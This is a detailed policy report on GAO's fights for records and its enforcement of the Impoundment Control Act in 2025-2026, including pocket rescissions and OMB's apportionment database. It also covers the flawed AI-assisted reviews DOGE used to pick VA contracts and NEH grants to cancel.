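In January 2017, Congress addressed one of Bates's objections, that nobody in Congress had approved the suit. It added a paragraph to the access statute that authorises the Comptroller General to obtain the records GAO's duties require, "including through the bringing of civil actions". Courts must recognise that authorisation until Congress repeals it. But standing is a constitutional requirement, so a judge could still decide that the Comptroller General has suffered no injury.

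A committee subpoena may now be the safer way to get records, because the McGahn ruling lets House committees sue to enforce their subpoenas. If an agency refuses GAO, a committee could subpoena the same records, and GAO's auditors could tell the committee which logs and test results to name.

The 2017 law also settled a narrower dispute over a national database of wages and newly hired workers. The health department had relied on the Social Security Act to keep GAO out of the database. A second provision, the U.S. Code's *Access to certain information* (2017), establishes that nothing in that Act limits GAO's access.

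Most disputes never reach a court or lead to a new law. In 2024 GAO complained that President Biden's Education Department had regularly delayed giving it information, and GAO had to ask members of Congress to intervene. GAO later exposed errors in the launch of a new student-aid form that led 432,000 fewer people to submit one, according to NOTUS's *The Trump Administration Keeps Ghosting Its Congressional Watchdog* (2026).

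### Auditing DOGE's access to data

In spring 2025 GAO began to examine how DOGE got into sensitive government databases. By the following spring it had published two reports on the subject, according to the Daily Herald's *Agencies won’t hand over records for an investigation*. One found that the Treasury had given a DOGE employee access to the government's payment systems without following its own security rules. The other concluded that DOGE had not accessed the computer systems of the National Labor Relations Board, which handles disputes between employers and unions, but GAO had examined only a limited period.

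Both audits were about who could get into databases. A committee would not learn from them whether DOGE had fed the data into an AI tool, which House Democrats had wanted to know. The same kind of evidence could help answer that question, though.

An auditor checking access has to examine both an account's permissions, which show what it was allowed to do, and its log, which shows what it did. In February 2025, a Treasury official told a court in a sworn statement that staff had meant to let a DOGE employee only read a payment database, but discovered that his account could also change it. They then checked the log, which showed that he had used the account only during a supervised demonstration and had altered nothing. An auditor would have needed the permissions to find the security failure and the log to rule out tampering.

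The NLRB audit is harder to interpret. A log can show that nobody entered a system only if it is complete and covers the right dates. Daniel Berulis, who worked in the board's IT department, told Congress in April 2025 that managers had instructed staff to keep no records of the accounts they created for DOGE, and that a large amount of data had then left the network. The board denied that it had given DOGE access. GAO left the disputed period out of its audit because the board's inspector general was already investigating Berulis's claims, so its finding does little to show whether he was right.

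For the same reason, auditors don't like to rely only on files an agency has selected. GAO asked the Department of Health and Human Services for screenshots and a routine meeting where officials would walk its staff through the systems. These would have let the auditors check the documents they already had against the systems themselves. The department refused both requests.

AI agents will make such audits harder if they work through employees' accounts. The log might then show that an official opened 40,000 tax files in an afternoon, when the official had only given one instruction to an agent. An agency can avoid this confusion by giving each agent its own account, but it has to do so before the auditors arrive.

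### The Dutch audit of nine algorithms

In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit checked nine algorithms used by Dutch public bodies against basic requirements for management, data quality, privacy, security and ethics. Six failed to meet at least one requirement. The police, for instance, did not check for bias in a system they used to predict where crime was likely.

Six failures out of nine is a poor result, but an algorithm could fail because nobody had checked it, even if it worked well. The court also picked systems that affected citizens, so its failure rate may not hold for government algorithms in general. Still, a member of parliament who read the audit would learn which checks each body had failed to make, which the American inventories rarely show.

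The court followed this with a wider survey in 2024. Seventy Dutch government organisations reported 433 AI systems and had not assessed the risks of more than half of them.

GAO published a framework for auditing AI in 2021, and the access statute entitles it to ask for similar evidence. Its broad reviews of federal AI have mostly checked whether agencies' lists and procedures were in order. Testing individual systems takes more staff, and GAO is shrinking. In *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*, GAO's acting head, Williams Brown (2026), asked Congress for enough money to employ 3,210 people, about 10% fewer than at the end of fiscal year 2024.

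### Refusals since 2025

GAO's managers told staff in May 2026 that they had faced "significant access issues" since President Trump returned to office. They named OMB, the housing, commerce and education departments, and the Small Business Administration as particularly uncooperative, NOTUS reported. Some agencies have refused requests, and others have not acknowledged that an audit is under way.

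Several agencies have told GAO that it lacks authority because a request came from a committee's senior minority member, who in each case was a Democrat. This argument has some basis in the law, which requires GAO to evaluate a programme when a chamber or a committee asks and doesn't mention individual members. But the same provision also lets the Comptroller General start an evaluation on their own initiative, and the right to records doesn't depend on who suggested the audit. GAO routinely works for both chairs and senior minority members. The objection will mostly cease to matter in January 2027, when Democrats take over the committees and can make the requests as chairs.

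The health department gave a different reason. According to a letter from Representative Bobby Scott, it was worried that what it gave GAO might not match what it had produced in lawsuits. Inconsistent answers can damage an agency's case, but the access statute has no exception for litigation, and GAO had offered several ways to protect the information. The department's spokeswoman said it had supplied extensive information, including several sets of documents and detailed written answers.

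Other refusals were more openly hostile. When GAO asked whether the administration was lawfully dismantling the foreign aid agency, OMB's top lawyer, Mark Paoletta, called its requests "voluminous, burdensome, and inappropriately invasive". He later led the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, where he complained of arbitrary deadlines and an audit begun for "hyper-partisan" Democrats. During much of 2025, GAO had to rely on public court filings, official notices and press releases to study the bureau.

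GAO also tried to find out whether DOGE's staff had completed their ethics and records training and declared their financial interests. The declarations could show whether anyone who handled government data had a stake in a company that might profit from it. GAO identified 206 people who had held DOGE positions in the White House between January 2025 and January 2026. It asked the White House and 25 agencies for their records, as MeriTalk reported:

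| Who GAO asked | What GAO received |
|---|---|
| The White House | Answers to some questions, but no training records or financial disclosures |
| Nine agencies | Records on 64 people |
| Six agencies | A reply that they had no such staff |
| Ten agencies | Nothing, or nothing in time |

Of the 64 people, 49 had completed ethics training, but only 18 had completed training on keeping records. White House officials said, without providing evidence, that DOGE staff got the same training as everyone else at the White House. GAO sent letters to Elon Musk at Tesla's headquarters and to a policy adviser at Tesla's Washington office. Someone signed for both letters, but GAO got no reply to either, according to NOTUS's *Congress’ Watchdog Is Still Struggling to Get Answers on DOGE*.

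GAO doesn't count the audits affected by such refusals, so it is hard to tell how common they are. Its general counsel said in 2026 that GAO was still getting what it needed for most of its work, and a spokeswoman said the vast majority of agencies cooperated. But the worst gaps in access are at OMB and in the White House, and OMB writes the rules for civilian AI. Delays also make audits more expensive, which matters more because GAO is losing staff.

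### Who chooses the auditor

The access statute allows the Comptroller General to take each step but does not require it. A Comptroller General who never wrote a formal letter or reported a refusal would break no law, and agencies could then ignore GAO's requests without consequence. The choice of Comptroller General may therefore matter as much as the statute.

The president nominates the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's own audit office, and the Senate confirms the choice. Roll Call's *GAO chief’s pending exit tees up battle for a successor* (2025) calls this arrangement an oddity of federal law. To give Congress a larger role, a 1980 law created a commission of ten senior members from both parties and both chambers, which must recommend at least three candidates. The Comptroller General serves a 15-year term. The president can't dismiss the Comptroller General, and Congress can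 do so only by impeachment or by a joint resolution for a cause such as neglect of duty.

The commission has seldom worked smoothly. In 1981 it agreed on eight names, and President Reagan chose one of them. In the 1990s and again in 2010, the two parties failed to agree and sent the president separate lists. *Bipartisan process for picking GAO chief breaks down* (Krawzak, 2026) reports that the first time this happened, President Clinton chose Walker, who was on both parties' lists and his own.

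The last Comptroller General, Gene Dodaro, finished his term at the end of 2025. In November 2026, after the Republicans had lost the Senate but before the new members took their seats, Trump nominated Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director for management. Ueland had suggested using AI to keep agencies' work in line with "presidential intent". The commission had not met. Staff of the Senate committee's Republican chair, Rand Paul, had asked some Democratic offices for names one Wednesday afternoon and wanted them by eight the next morning. In response to complaints, Paul said that Democrats had known about the vacancy for months and that the parties had sent separate lists last time too.

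At his November 19 hearing, Ueland promised to be impartial, telling senators, "I'm not here as a plant, a stooge, a lackey for anybody" (Bracken, 2026, *Ueland says he wouldn’t be a White House ‘lackey’*). He argued that his experience at OMB would help GAO, and said he had barely discussed the job with his boss, budget director Russell Vought, who has said that GAO shouldn't exist.

Democrats doubted that Ueland could audit an office he had helped to run. Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, asked how Congress could trust him with GAO while OMB was refusing to cooperate with GAO's audits. Ueland would also inherit GAO's disputes with OMB over withheld money, along with the power to sue over them. Walker and Dodaro objected to the process, saying the law required it to go through the commission. James Lankford, a Republican, thought the White House had followed the letter of the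 law but wasn't completely sure it had followed the spirit.

A nominee from the president's staff could still be independent, particularly with a 15-year term and no fear of dismissal. But that security also makes a bad appointment very hard to reverse, because a joint resolution to remove him would need the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Dutch law leaves the executive less choice, because the government appoints members of the Court of Audit from a list of three drawn up by the lower house.

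The committee approved Ueland 8–7 on December 1, along party lines. Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican, then refused to let the Senate confirm him quickly as part of a group of nominees. Tillis said he objected to the way the White House had bypassed Congress, not to Ueland himself, according to Political Wire's *Thom Tillis Confirms He’ll Keep Blocking Nominee* (2026). Another Republican, John Curtis, supported Ueland after getting assurances about GAO's independence.

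Raw Story's *Trump snubbed again as outgoing GOP senator stalls ‘nuclear’ rush* (2026) reported that, as of December 4, Republican leaders had dropped Ueland from the group and had to decide whether to use scarce floor time for a separate vote. If the nomination fails, Maggie Hassan, the Democrat who takes over the committee in January, plans to look for a candidate both parties can support, though Trump would still have to nominate that person.

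## Can an executive refuse to spend what the legislature has voted?

GAO can sue the executive over money as well as records. Congress created this power in the Impoundment Control Act of 1974, after President Nixon refused to spend billions of dollars it had voted for clean water, housing and other programmes. The Act also covers inaction, so an agency with money for rural clinics could break it without announcing anything, by never inviting clinics to apply.

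### What the Act allows

GAO's *Impoundment Control Act* describes two ways a president may withhold money. One is a deferral, which postpones spending. The president may defer spending to prepare for contingencies, to save money when needs change or work becomes more efficient, or when another law specifically permits it. Disagreeing with a programme is not a valid reason, and no deferral may run past the end of the fiscal year on September 30.

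A rescission cancels the money altogether. The president can propose one for any reason by sending Congress a "special message", but only Congress can enact it, by passing a bill. Limits on debate stop a Senate minority from blocking that bill. Agencies may withhold the money for 45 days, not counting long recesses, while Congress considers the request. If Congress passes nothing in that time, the agencies must release the money, and the president can't propose the same cut again.

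GAO has to review every special message and tell Congress about any impoundment the president failed to report. If an agency still won't release the money, GAO can sue. In the Act's first fifty years it sued only once, in 1975, over housing subsidies, and the government released the money before the court ruled.

A delay needs no special message if the agency is taking reasonable steps to run the programme and can't avoid the hold-up. GAO calls this a programmatic delay, and it is lawful.

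### GAO's findings in 2025

After President Trump returned to office in January 2025, agencies froze or cancelled money for many programmes without sending Congress a message. In the ten decisions that GAO listed as recent, it found violations in four, none in four, and a mix in two. GAO faulted the health department over medical research grants and Head Start, a preschool programme. It cleared the Interior Department's pause of a water-recycling programme and staff cuts at three Homeland Security offices that handle complaints.

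GAO has cleared budget director Russell Vought's own administration in four decisions, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that GAO's legal judgements depend on whether a Democrat is in the White House.

GAO also cleared a similar delay in Trump's first term. In May 2017 the Energy Department held up new research awards to check that they fitted the new administration's priorities, but it then approved them in batches and had released nearly all the money by September. GAO used this case as a benchmark in *Department of Homeland Security* (2025), a decision about the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). FEMA also put grants under review in 2025, but it withdrew planned awards, took back money it had already paid, and in some programmes committed almost nothing after February. GAO concluded that FEMA meant to stop three programmes, including one that pays for emergency food and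 shelter.

Homeland Security, FEMA's parent department, never answered GAO's questions, so GAO based its decision on public spending data, sworn testimony and court files. The executive has to justify withholding funds, so not answering didn't help the department. But this kind of review works only when outsiders can see what an agency spends. If FEMA's spending records had been secret, GAO might have had nothing to compare with earlier years.

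### Three requests to cancel money

Trump used the Act's procedure on June 3, 2025, when he asked Congress to cancel about $9.4 billion from 22 accounts, mostly for foreign aid and public broadcasting. Congress approved most of the cuts, and he signed the Rescissions Act of 2025 on July 24. No president had gotten Congress to pass a rescission bill under the Act since 1992, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pocket Rescissions and the Impoundment Control Act* (2025).

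GAO found the request proper, but it couldn't confirm that agencies were withholding only the amounts in the message. GAO's *Impoundment Control Act of 1974* (2025) records that OMB declined to supply its current instructions to agencies. The State Department, the Treasury and the foreign aid agency didn't reply in time. The African Development Foundation replied but couldn't say how much it was withholding, because its budget staff were on administrative leave.

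The next two requests were pocket rescissions, which a president sends so late that the money expires while Congress is still considering the request. The table compares all three on the assumption that no long recess stopped the 45-day clock.

| Request sent | Amount | Days left before September 30 | 45 days end | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 3, 2025 | About $9.4 billion | 119 | July 18 | Congress cancelled about $9 billion |
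| August 28, 2025 | $4.9 billion | 33 | October 12 | The Supreme Court let the withholding continue, and Congress passed no bill |
| September 25, 2026 | About $810 million | 5 | November 9 | Grant recipients and states sued |

A president has to send the request by August 16 to give Congress its full 45 days before September 30. Even a request sent that day would leave agencies no time to award grants if Congress rejected it. Under the administration's theory, a late request succeeds whether or not Congress agrees, because the president can withhold the money until it expires.

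*Watchdog says Trump can't cancel more than $800M in spending* (Freking, 2026) reported that the August 2025 request to rescind foreign aid was the first pocket rescission in nearly 50 years.

### The argument over the law

The Act provides that money proposed for rescission "shall be made available for obligation" unless Congress completes a rescission bill within 45 days. GAO and OMB read this sentence differently.

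OMB argues that the Act doesn't forbid a late request. The Act lets the president withhold money for 45 days and doesn't mention releasing it sooner if it is about to expire. OMB also points out that the Act explicitly bars deferrals from continuing into the next fiscal year. Because the rules on rescissions contain no such limit, OMB concludes that Congress meant to let withholding under a rescission request continue past the end of the fiscal year.

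GAO replies that the sentence requires the agency to make the money available unless Congress passes a bill. The agency can't make money available after it expires, so the president has to release it early enough for the agency to spend it sensibly. How early depends on the programme, since a grant competition takes longer than a payment to an existing contractor.

GAO argues that an appropriation is a law, and that under the Constitution a president can't repeal a law alone. In *Clinton v. City of New York* (1998), the Supreme Court struck down a statute that let the president cancel individual items of spending after signing them into law. GAO thinks OMB's reading would give the president much the same power. The administration answers that the money lapses because of the expiry date Congress set, so nobody has repealed anything.

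GAO has the stronger case, because OMB's reading would turn a law that Congress passed to restrain impoundment into permission to impound every September. Lawyers for the housing groups that sued in 2026 point out that, under that reading, a president could send the request one minute before the money expired. OMB's comparison with deferrals is still a fair textual point, and GAO's *What is a “Pocket Rescission” and is It Legal?* (2025) acknowledges that GAO's own view has changed over the decades.

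Vought also argues more broadly that the Act is unconstitutional because presidents have always had some power to spend less than Congress voted. On this view, an appropriation sets only a maximum. Supporters cite Thomas Jefferson, who in 1803 put off spending $50,000 on gunboats. But the law authorised "not exceeding" fifteen boats, so it allowed Jefferson to buy fewer. In 1969 William Rehnquist, then a Justice Department lawyer and later chief justice, advised the Nixon administration that he could find little support for a general power to refuse to spend.

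Britain ordinarily follows something like the ceiling theory. Parliament's votes limit what departments may spend, and ministers can usually spend less. But a parliamentary majority that objects can remove the government, while Congress has to rely far more on the appropriation being binding.

### Who may sue

Courts have said more about who can sue than about whether pocket rescissions are legal. In February 2025, non-profits that depended on foreign aid grants sued over frozen funds, and the next month a district court ordered the administration to make the money available.

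The appeals court in Washington threw out much of that order on August 28, in *Global Health Council v. Trump*. The groups had argued that the president was violating the separation of powers. The court held that they were really accusing him of breaking a statute, and that they couldn't turn that accusation into a constitutional claim. They had also relied on the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets people challenge unlawful agency decisions unless another statute rules out such challenges. The court held that the Impoundment Control Act does, because Congress left its enforcement to the Comptroller General.

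The judges left open the possibility that a group might sue to enforce the appropriation, a separate law, instead of the Impoundment Control Act. The president sent his $4.9 billion request within hours of the decision, and the groups went back to the district court with that argument. On September 3 the court ordered the government to commit $10 billion of expiring foreign aid, including the $4.9 billion. The court went further than GAO, apparently concluding that the president can't withhold money at all while Congress considers a request, though the Congressional Research Service notes that presidents of both parties have withheld money this way.

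On September 26, four days before the money expired, the Supreme Court let the administration keep withholding the $4.9 billion. In a short order, the Court said the government had "made a sufficient showing" that the Impoundment Control Act ruled out the suit, according to Roll Call's *Trump’s funding cancellation violates budget law, GAO says* (2026). It also thought the harm to the president's conduct of foreign affairs probably outweighed the harm to the groups. The order was interim, and the Court warned against treating it as a final ruling, but the administration still got what it wanted because the money expired.

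If the Court eventually adopts that view, the Comptroller General may be the only person who can enforce the Act. The choice of Comptroller General would then affect whether Congress can enforce its spending laws. Trump's nominee, Eric Ueland, comes from OMB. Even a Comptroller General who was willing to sue could lose. The administration would probably argue that an officer of Congress has no standing to sue, which is how Vice President Cheney defeated GAO's suit for records in 2002.

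GAO may also be unable to sue before the money expires, because the Act makes it wait 25 days after notifying Congress. GAO published its review of the August 2025 request on September 12. If it had given formal notice of a suit that day, it could have sued on about October 7, a week after the money expired. The 2026 request came five days before the money expired, so GAO could not wait for the request and still sue in time.

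GAO could start earlier if it learned earlier that an agency was withholding money. *Administration Again Illegally Impounds Federal Funds*, from the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a think tank critical of the administration, argues that agencies had been withholding the money in the 2026 request for months. The housing department, for example, allegedly invited applications for counselling grants five months late and then missed its own August date for awarding them. GAO would have needed good evidence by late August that the department didn't intend to spend the money, because deliberate stalling looks much like slowness from outside.

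### The September 2026 request

The second pocket rescission covered 11 accounts for domestic programmes in health, education, housing and other fields. The House had already left Washington and was not due back until after the November elections, so Congress had no realistic way to vote on it.

GAO replied four days later. Its *Impoundment Control Act of 1974* (2026) repeated that the president "may not force the expiration of budget authority" that Congress had enacted and not rescinded. Vought dismissed it, and White House officials have said they don't feel bound by an office that belongs to Congress. John Thune, the Republican Senate leader, said many senators agreed with some of the cuts but expected the process to end up in court. Susan Collins, the Republican who chaired the Senate Appropriations Committee, condemned the move.

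By October 2 at least three groups of plaintiffs had sued over the funding clawback, according to Roll Call's *Court challenges mount over Trump's funding clawback* (2026). A coalition including California, Michigan and Oregon sued in a federal court in California. An association of education grant recipients sued over $24.9 million for programmes that help migrant families. Ten housing organisations sued over counselling for home buyers and people facing foreclosure.

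The housing case moved fastest. The National Urban League's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) says the request would cancel $56.1 million of the $57.5 million Congress had voted for counselling. The groups suing argue that the appropriation requires the department to spend the money, an argument the appeals court left open. They also make a free-speech claim, because the White House publicly justified the cut by calling some of the groups radical and criticised one for believing that housing is a human right.

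A free-speech claim may survive even if only GAO can enforce the Impoundment Control Act, because the right to free speech belongs to the groups. The White House supplied much of the evidence for this claim. An administration that gave a more neutral reason, or none, would be harder to sue on this ground.

Late on September 30, Judge Jia Cobb suspended the deadline for the housing money. She wrote that she was "not presently in a position to grant or deny" the wider request (Hood-Nuño, 2026, *US Judge blocks housing grant cuts while anti-DEI challenge proceeds*). The government objected that a court can't override a deadline set by Congress (Miller, *Judge temporarily blocks Trump’s efforts to cut $56M in housing funding*). Cobb's order removes the advantage of waiting until the last week, at least for this money, but it doesn't settle who is right.

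The administration will find it harder to repeat its 2025 success, because counselling for American home buyers has little to do with foreign affairs. It had also told the Supreme Court that private lawsuits would disrupt the dialogue the Act sets up between the branches. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities argues that a request sent after the House has gone home leaves no room for dialogue. No court has upheld a pocket rescission on the merits. But the argument that only GAO may sue applies equally to domestic money, and it could still defeat the claims based on spending laws.

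Private suits over other cuts have sometimes succeeded. *Trump's Education Funding Maneuvers Were Illegal, Judges Rule* (Lieberman, 2026) reports that in September 2026 judges ruled against the administration over cancelled teacher-training grants and withheld education research money. But a plaintiff must have expected the money and be able to afford a lawyer. When an agency never opens a grant competition, the clinics or schools that would have won grants may not know what they lost.

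Congress could close the gap by amending the Act. The Congressional Research Service lists several ways, such as barring late requests, requiring agencies to release money while they can still spend it, shortening GAO's 25-day wait, or stating that private groups may sue. Any of these changes would need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Members could attach a change to a spending bill the president wants. Democrats were working on tighter wording in September.

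### When the evidence arrives late

On October 7, 2026, GAO issued three more decisions, two of which found violations.

The health department cut the staff who ran research grants at the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, and the agency then awarded fewer grants. GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services* calls this an impoundment. Congress had given the agency a lump sum and wide discretion over which projects to fund, but the agency still had to spend the money on something the law allowed. The ruling matters for an executive that replaces staff with software, because an agency can't excuse unspent grant money by saying it dismissed the people who awarded the grants.

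The second violation was at the Environmental Protection Agency, which had committed over $1.5 billion to community grants under a 2022 law. In early 2025 the agency decided to end the programme, stopped paying and then terminated the grants. Congress later cancelled the programme's uncommitted money. GAO's *U.S. Environmental Protection Agency* finds that both stopping the payments and terminating the grants broke the Act.

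Public spending records cleared the Education Department in the remaining case. The department had looked suspicious because it hadn't invited new applications in 2025 for child care grants for low-income students. But GAO's *U.S. Department of Education* reports that it was committing money at its usual rate and in the amount a congressional committee had recommended.

These findings appeared about a year after fiscal year 2025 ended, and more than a year and a half after some of the decisions they describe. They may help in court or in the next budget negotiation, but they don't reopen a closed laboratory.

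OMB does sometimes answer GAO, as when it gave its legal views for *Application of the Antideficiency Act*, GAO's November 2026 decision on whether three agencies had spent emergency money before it was legally available. GAO could decide that dispute without internal records because it depended on the wording of a public message from the president. Impoundment cases more often depend on what officials intended and when they made their decision, which is information an agency can withhold.

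### AI that picked what to cut

In 2025 some officials used AI to choose which spending to cancel. The best-documented cases involve DOGE.

ProPublica reported in June 2025 that a DOGE engineer with no background in government or health care had written a program to find contracts the Department of Veterans Affairs did not need. The program used a language model to judge, from roughly the first 10,000 characters of each contract, whether the work was essential. The model labelled more than 2,000 contracts "munchable", meaning the department could cancel them.

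The program made large errors. It valued more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth only about $35,000. It also had little information about which jobs the department's own staff could do. The engineer told ProPublica that he wouldn't recommend acting on the program's results without checking them. The department defended its review process.

ProPublica found at least two dozen contracts on the list that the department had since cancelled, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing machine used in cancer research. Officials may have cancelled some of them for reasons other than the program's label. The department had cancelled nearly 600 contracts in all, and Democrats in Congress had asked for details without success.

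In April 2025 the government cancelled more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, at the National Endowment for the Humanities, which funds research, museums and documentaries. Scholarly associations sued, and the evidence showed that DOGE staff had put short descriptions of grants into ChatGPT and asked whether each related "at all" to diversity, equity and inclusion. They asked for an answer of under 120 characters, beginning with yes or no. One grant ChatGPT flagged was for replacing a museum's heating and air-conditioning system.

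The question made that kind of error likely. Almost any museum hopes to serve a diverse public, so a model asked to find any connection at all will usually find one. A committee could see this problem at once by reading the prompt, but would have missed it if told only that staff had "reviewed" the grants. The public learned of the prompt through a lawsuit.

Using AI to pick a contract or grant to cancel doesn't by itself break the Impoundment Control Act. An agency that lawfully cancels a contract can often spend the money on something else the appropriation allows. If it lets the money expire, it may have impounded it, regardless of how good the software was. Investigators therefore need the prompts and outputs to judge why the agency made the cut, and the spending records to find out what happened to the money.

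## Can legislators see public money move as it is released?

GAO needs early evidence that the executive is withholding money if it is to sue before the money expires. That evidence can first appear in an apportionment, the step at which OMB releases the money to an agency. If OMB holds back a clinic programme's money in March, the apportionment shows it that month, but the missing grants may not stand out in spending data until the money is about to expire.

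Congress used to see very few of these decisions. In 2019 OMB used apportionments to stop the Defense Department from spending about $214 million in security aid for Ukraine. Members learned of it that August through a whistleblower's complaint, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025). GAO found the withholding illegal in January 2020, more than three months after the fiscal year ended.

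### The posting laws

In March 2022 Congress used that year's spending law to require OMB to publish every apportionment, including the footnotes, within two business days of approving it. Congress made the rule permanent that December. The approving official must give a written reason for each footnote on apportioned money. The files must also be in an open format that software can read and anyone can reuse, as CREW and Protect Democracy's *Brief for Appellees* (2026) explains.

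OMB relies on stock phrases in its written reasons, which makes them less useful. One reason reads, in full, "Footnote specifies the source of funding."

OMB opened the database in July 2022. Budget experts found it cumbersome, so Protect Democracy spent ten months building a searchable version, OpenOMB, which it launched in October 2024. OpenOMB draws all its data from OMB's database.

### Removal and restoration

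On March 24, 2025, as lawsuits over frozen money multiplied, OMB took the database down without notice. Five days later Vought told the appropriations committees that OMB would no longer run it. He argued that apportionments are interim decisions that often change, so publishing them reveals the executive's deliberations. He also wrote that publication had already made OMB less candid with agencies, and that publishing some files might endanger national security or foreign policy.

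GAO, which was using the data in its impoundment investigations, disagreed and asked OMB to restore it. Leaders of both parties in Congress asked for the same thing, according to a *New York Times* report cited in *Brief of United States Representative Rosa DeLauro* (DeLauro and Murray, 2026). Protect Democracy and Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW), a watchdog group, sued in April.

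Judge Emmet Sullivan ruled for both groups on July 21. OMB had not denied breaking the posting law but argued that the law was unconstitutional because it gave Congress an active part in carrying out the laws, which is the president's job. Sullivan answered that the law requires OMB only to publish its decisions and leaves it free to make them. He also rejected the claim that apportionments are deliberations, because they legally bind the agencies. An apportionment is not a draft just because OMB can revise it later, any more than a statute is a draft because Congress can amend it.

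Vought's point about candour is stronger. An official who knows that the public will read an instruction within two days may prefer to give it by telephone, leaving no record for a committee to find. But this is an argument about whether the law is wise, a question Congress had already decided by passing it.

On August 9 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the ruling while the government appealed. In a statement attached to the *Order* (2025), Judge Karen Henderson wrote that on appropriations "congressional power is at its zenith". That month she also wrote the court's opinion against the foreign aid groups in *Global Health Council*, so she did not reliably vote against the administration. OMB restored the database on August 15, after 144 days. Thirteen days later the president sent Congress his $4.9 billion pocket rescission.

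Outsiders have found it easier to enforce the duty to publish than the duty to spend. A plaintiff can sue for information if a statute requires the government to publish it and withholding it causes the kind of harm Congress wanted to prevent. Henderson thought Protect Democracy's case was even simpler, because OMB had damaged the group's investment in its website. But only the Comptroller General may be able to enforce the Impoundment Control Act. If OMB had sent apportionments only to committees, the two groups would probably have had no case, and Congress would have had to fight to get the files itself.

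### Spend plans

The restored files left out some spend plans, which are agencies' accounts of how they will use their money, usually in more detail than an apportionment gives. At least 131 of the 2,245 apportionments that OMB approved between March 24 and September 5, 2025, had a binding footnote that referred to a spend plan OMB had not published.

OMB had asked for these plans before. An older kind of footnote releases money once the agency has submitted a plan, sometimes after a short wait, such as the ten business days in OpenOMB's *Agency Operations and Award Management*. Under the newer kind, the agency may spend only in line with a plan that OMB has agreed to.

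The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2026) reproduces one such footnote for the health department. It required a plan that listed expected grants and described how the spending "aligns with Administration priorities". Until OMB agreed to the plan, the department could pay only salaries and whatever else the law required.

A reader who sees only the apportionment can badly misjudge how much an agency may spend. Protect Democracy's *Apportionment Abuses Scorecard* gives the example of an account with $510 million whose spend plan approves $232 million. The apportionment makes the whole sum look available, but the agency can't spend the other $278 million.

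OMB argued that the plans only informed its decisions and that the previous administration hadn't published them either. Sullivan rejected both arguments in January 2026. Under OMB's own manual, a plan is legally binding if a footnote refers to it in this way. CREW had shown that fewer than 0.25% of the 22,361 earlier apportionments seemed to incorporate a plan's terms, compared with 5.8% of the new batch. Sullivan ordered OMB to publish all such plans approved since March 24, 2025, and all future ones.

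The footnotes OMB used to move its instructions into spend plans look more like an attempt to control agencies' spending in finer detail, with secrecy as a side effect, than an attempt to hide the instructions. The whole database was offline for most of that period, so OMB had little need to hide them elsewhere.

The government's appeal against the July 2025 ruling is pending. The appeals court scheduled arguments for October 13, 2026, according to the Constitutional Accountability Center's *Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington v. Office of Management* (2026), and OMB has to keep posting in the meantime. If the government won on standing, the posting law would remain valid but outsiders could no longer enforce it. A ruling that the Constitution bars Congress from making the executive publish binding spending decisions would also make the law requiring inventories of government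 AI look vulnerable.

### Reading one apportionment

On September 19, 2026, OMB approved an apportionment for the border agency, Customs and Border Protection. The money comes mainly from the tax and spending law of July 2025 and remains available until 2029. The upper part of the file shows where the money comes from, and the lower part shows what the agency may do with it. These are the first lines of OpenOMB's *Operations and Support* (2026):

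| Line | Meaning | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 1000 | Money left from the previous year | $7,882,676,631 |
| 1021 | Money recovered from earlier commitments | $200,000 |
| 1800, 1801 and 1840 | Payments received, owed or expected for work done for others | $865,745,593 |
| 1920 | Total available | $8,748,622,224 |
| 6011 | Work that others pay for | $865,745,593 |
| 6031 | Border wall, and clearing of carrizo cane, a tall reed | $43,749,000 |
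| 6032 | Personnel, with a binding footnote | $876,198,000 |

Other lines divide the remaining $7 billion or so. Line 6011 exactly matches the payments from others, so it needs little attention. A committee would want to look at line 6032, because its footnote releases the money "with the understanding that" the Department of Homeland Security will keep working with OMB on a hiring plan that uses existing funds as far as possible.

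The footnote doesn't forbid the agency from hiring, and it may have no effect. But officials face penalties for breaking a binding footnote, and a cautious one might wait for the plan before spending much of the $876 million. Sullivan's order probably doesn't require OMB to publish the hiring plan, because the footnote doesn't limit spending to what an agreed plan allows, so a committee would have to ask for it.

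This was the tenth version of the apportionment in a year, and OMB had approved six of the ten since early July. Its table listed the same amounts as the ninth version. A reader has to compare versions to see what OMB changed, because the totals alone may not show it.

Totals can also hide a restriction on a small programme. OpenOMB's *State Child Nutrition Programs* covers $37.8 billion, most of it released quarterly, as usual. But $18.7 million for a programme called Team Nutrition is available only under an agreed spend plan. OMB could withhold all of that money and reduce the account's spending by only about 0.05 per cent.

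OMB can also keep money from an agency without using a footnote. It may release funds by quarter (Category A) or by project (Category B), or reserve them for a later year (Category C). If a project line is labelled "unallocated", its money isn't assigned to any project, so the agency can't spend it.

Suppose Congress votes $100 million for rural clinics, available for two years. OMB puts $40 million on a line for grants, $30 million on an unallocated line and $30 million in Category C. The apportionment still adds up to $100 million, but clinics can compete for only $40 million this year. If a footnote makes the grant money available only after OMB approves a spend plan, clinics can't compete for any of it until then.

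Each of these entries can have a legitimate explanation. An agency with two-year money usually should save some of it, and OMB may hold a sum as unallocated while the agency works out how to divide it. Size and timing matter more than the label. In another account, also called *Operations and Support*, the Category C entry is $23,149 of leftover funds. An unallocated line is much less worrying in November than in August, when a grant competition can no longer finish before the money expires.

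### Protect Democracy's counts for 2026

Protect Democracy has counted how often OMB used these methods in fiscal year 2026. The group is a party to the lawsuit and calls the practices abuses, but it links its counts to public files so anyone can check them.

| What it counted | Number | One of its examples |
|---|---|---|
| Apportionments with a binding spend plan | 182 | A plan that delayed hundreds of millions of dollars for education research |
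| Apportionments with a footnote enforcing a policy | 219 | Homeless assistance tied to a presidential order on crime and disorder |
| Apportionments with money on unallocated lines | 167 | $1.9 billion for disaster response, held until June 11, 2026 |
| Appropriations that OMB apportioned late | 164 | $202 million for peacekeeping, released 19 days before it expired |

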